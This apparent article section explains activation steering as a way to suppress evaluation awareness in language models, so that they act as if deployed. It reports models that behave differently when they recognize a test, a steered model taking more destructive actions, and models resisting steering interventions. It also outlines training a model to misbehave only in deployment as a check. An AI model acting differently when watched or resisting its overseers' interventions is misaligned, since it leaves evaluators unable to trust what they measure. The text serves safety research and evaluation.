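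Researchers can also test steering on a model whose hidden behaviour they already know. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to write Python type hints, which are optional labels in code, only when it recognized an evaluation. A steering vector then made it act during evaluation as it would in deployment. This shows that such steering can work, although a habit that researchers planted may be easier to suppress than one that arose during ordinary training. Anthropic took the prompts for two of its four Claude Opus 4.6 vectors from this work.

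### Side effects and use in deployment

Steering a large model can have side effects that a coherence score would miss. In 2024 Anthropic steered features related to social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. It found a moderate range of strengths that left general ability largely intact, but steering a feature tied to one kind of bias could also change another. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, steering that model towards positive emotions reduced its deliberation and increased destructive actions.

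Anthropic has also considered steering as a safeguard in a released product. The original system card for Claude Fable 5, quoted in Willison (2026), lists steering vectors among the methods for limiting help with frontier AI development. Anthropic would not have told users when these limits applied. It reversed the policy within 48 hours after strong criticism, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The text described an initial version of the safeguards, according to the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Critics objected to the secrecy, so the reversal isn't evidence that steering failed technically.

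### From a 3B result to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose, as an invented example, that a team subtracts a test-awareness vector from Llama-3.2-3B at layer 14, with a relative strength of 0.15. Harmful tool calls rise from 1% to 6% of 500 scenarios, and 95% of answers stay coherent. The team wants to know whether a frontier model also behaves better during tests than in real use.

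It can reuse its prompts, its scoring method and its hypothesis. At 70B it would have to measure the following again:

1. The vector. The team should compute one in the 70B model and compare it with a version mapped from the 3B model. If both work, the claim that the direction exists is much stronger.

2. The layer and strength. Layer 14 is halfway through the small model, but neither layer 14 nor layer 40 is a safe guess for an 80-layer model, so the team has to search for both settings again.

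3. The damage. This includes coherence over whole agent transcripts, success on harmless tool tasks, and the share of answers that the team discards as garbled.

4. The controls. These should include vectors from many unrelated sentence pairs.

5. The suppression itself. A fall in remarks about testing is not enough, because the model may still represent the test internally. If awareness remains, continued good behaviour proves little.

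6. The behaviour. If a model misbehaves in none of $n$ independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Zero cases in 50 trials allows a rate of 6%, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

For a frontier model, the developer or an evaluator with internal access would have to repeat all six measurements on the final version, with its normal reasoning, tools and instructions. The 70B result can't replace any of them, but it can narrow the search for a vector and reveal a flawed scoring method with less compute than a frontier run would need.

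If steering reveals no misbehaviour, the team also needs to show that the test could have detected it. The team could train a copy of the frontier model to misbehave only when it classifies its context as deployment, then check that the same steering exposes the behaviour. If it doesn't, finding no misbehaviour in the original model is weak evidence that it would behave well when deployed.

Current practice falls short of this standard. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. Its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and still recommended a deeper investigation of evaluation awareness. Alongside behavioural tests and monitoring, Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 includes analyses of the model's internals to check how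 reliable the alignment assessment is.

### Whether steering will keep working

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* expects simple steering to stop working on more capable models. The model would recover from a weak push, a strong one would ruin its abilities, and eventually no strength in between would be useful. The post says suppressing test awareness is likely to fail in this way, since it means making a model believe something false. It also notes that a belief about being tested is vaguer than a well-known fact and may be easier to change.

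Steering resistance is another concern because, as McKenzie and colleagues point out, a model cannot distinguish a helpful intervention from an attack. The same recovery that protects it against hostile edits could also defeat a safeguard. They suggest that prompts might reduce the resistance where researchers want steering to work, just as other prompts increased it.

Commenters on the post objected that it tested only the simplest kind of steering. They argued that larger models may represent concepts along curved surfaces, so steering in a straight line would move activations out of their natural region. Methods that follow those surfaces could then improve along with the models. A commenter developing AntiPaSTO, which steers through a model's weights instead of its activations, reported no clear limit in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues' diffusion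 correction is also meant to keep activations natural.

The author replied that safety would still depend on finding a new method for each generation of models. That is a serious drawback for a safeguard, which has to work on the day a model is released, and a smaller one for a research tool.

Current evidence suggests that steering still works in large models. It changed the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6 at a strength that left the output coherent, and a direction from a 1.7B model still worked in a 235B model. Neither result shows that steering can fully suppress a belief in a frontier model. The strongest support for the pessimistic view would come from a test that applied the best available method, rather than the simplest, to several sizes of one model family and found that the range of usable strengths still narrowed with size.
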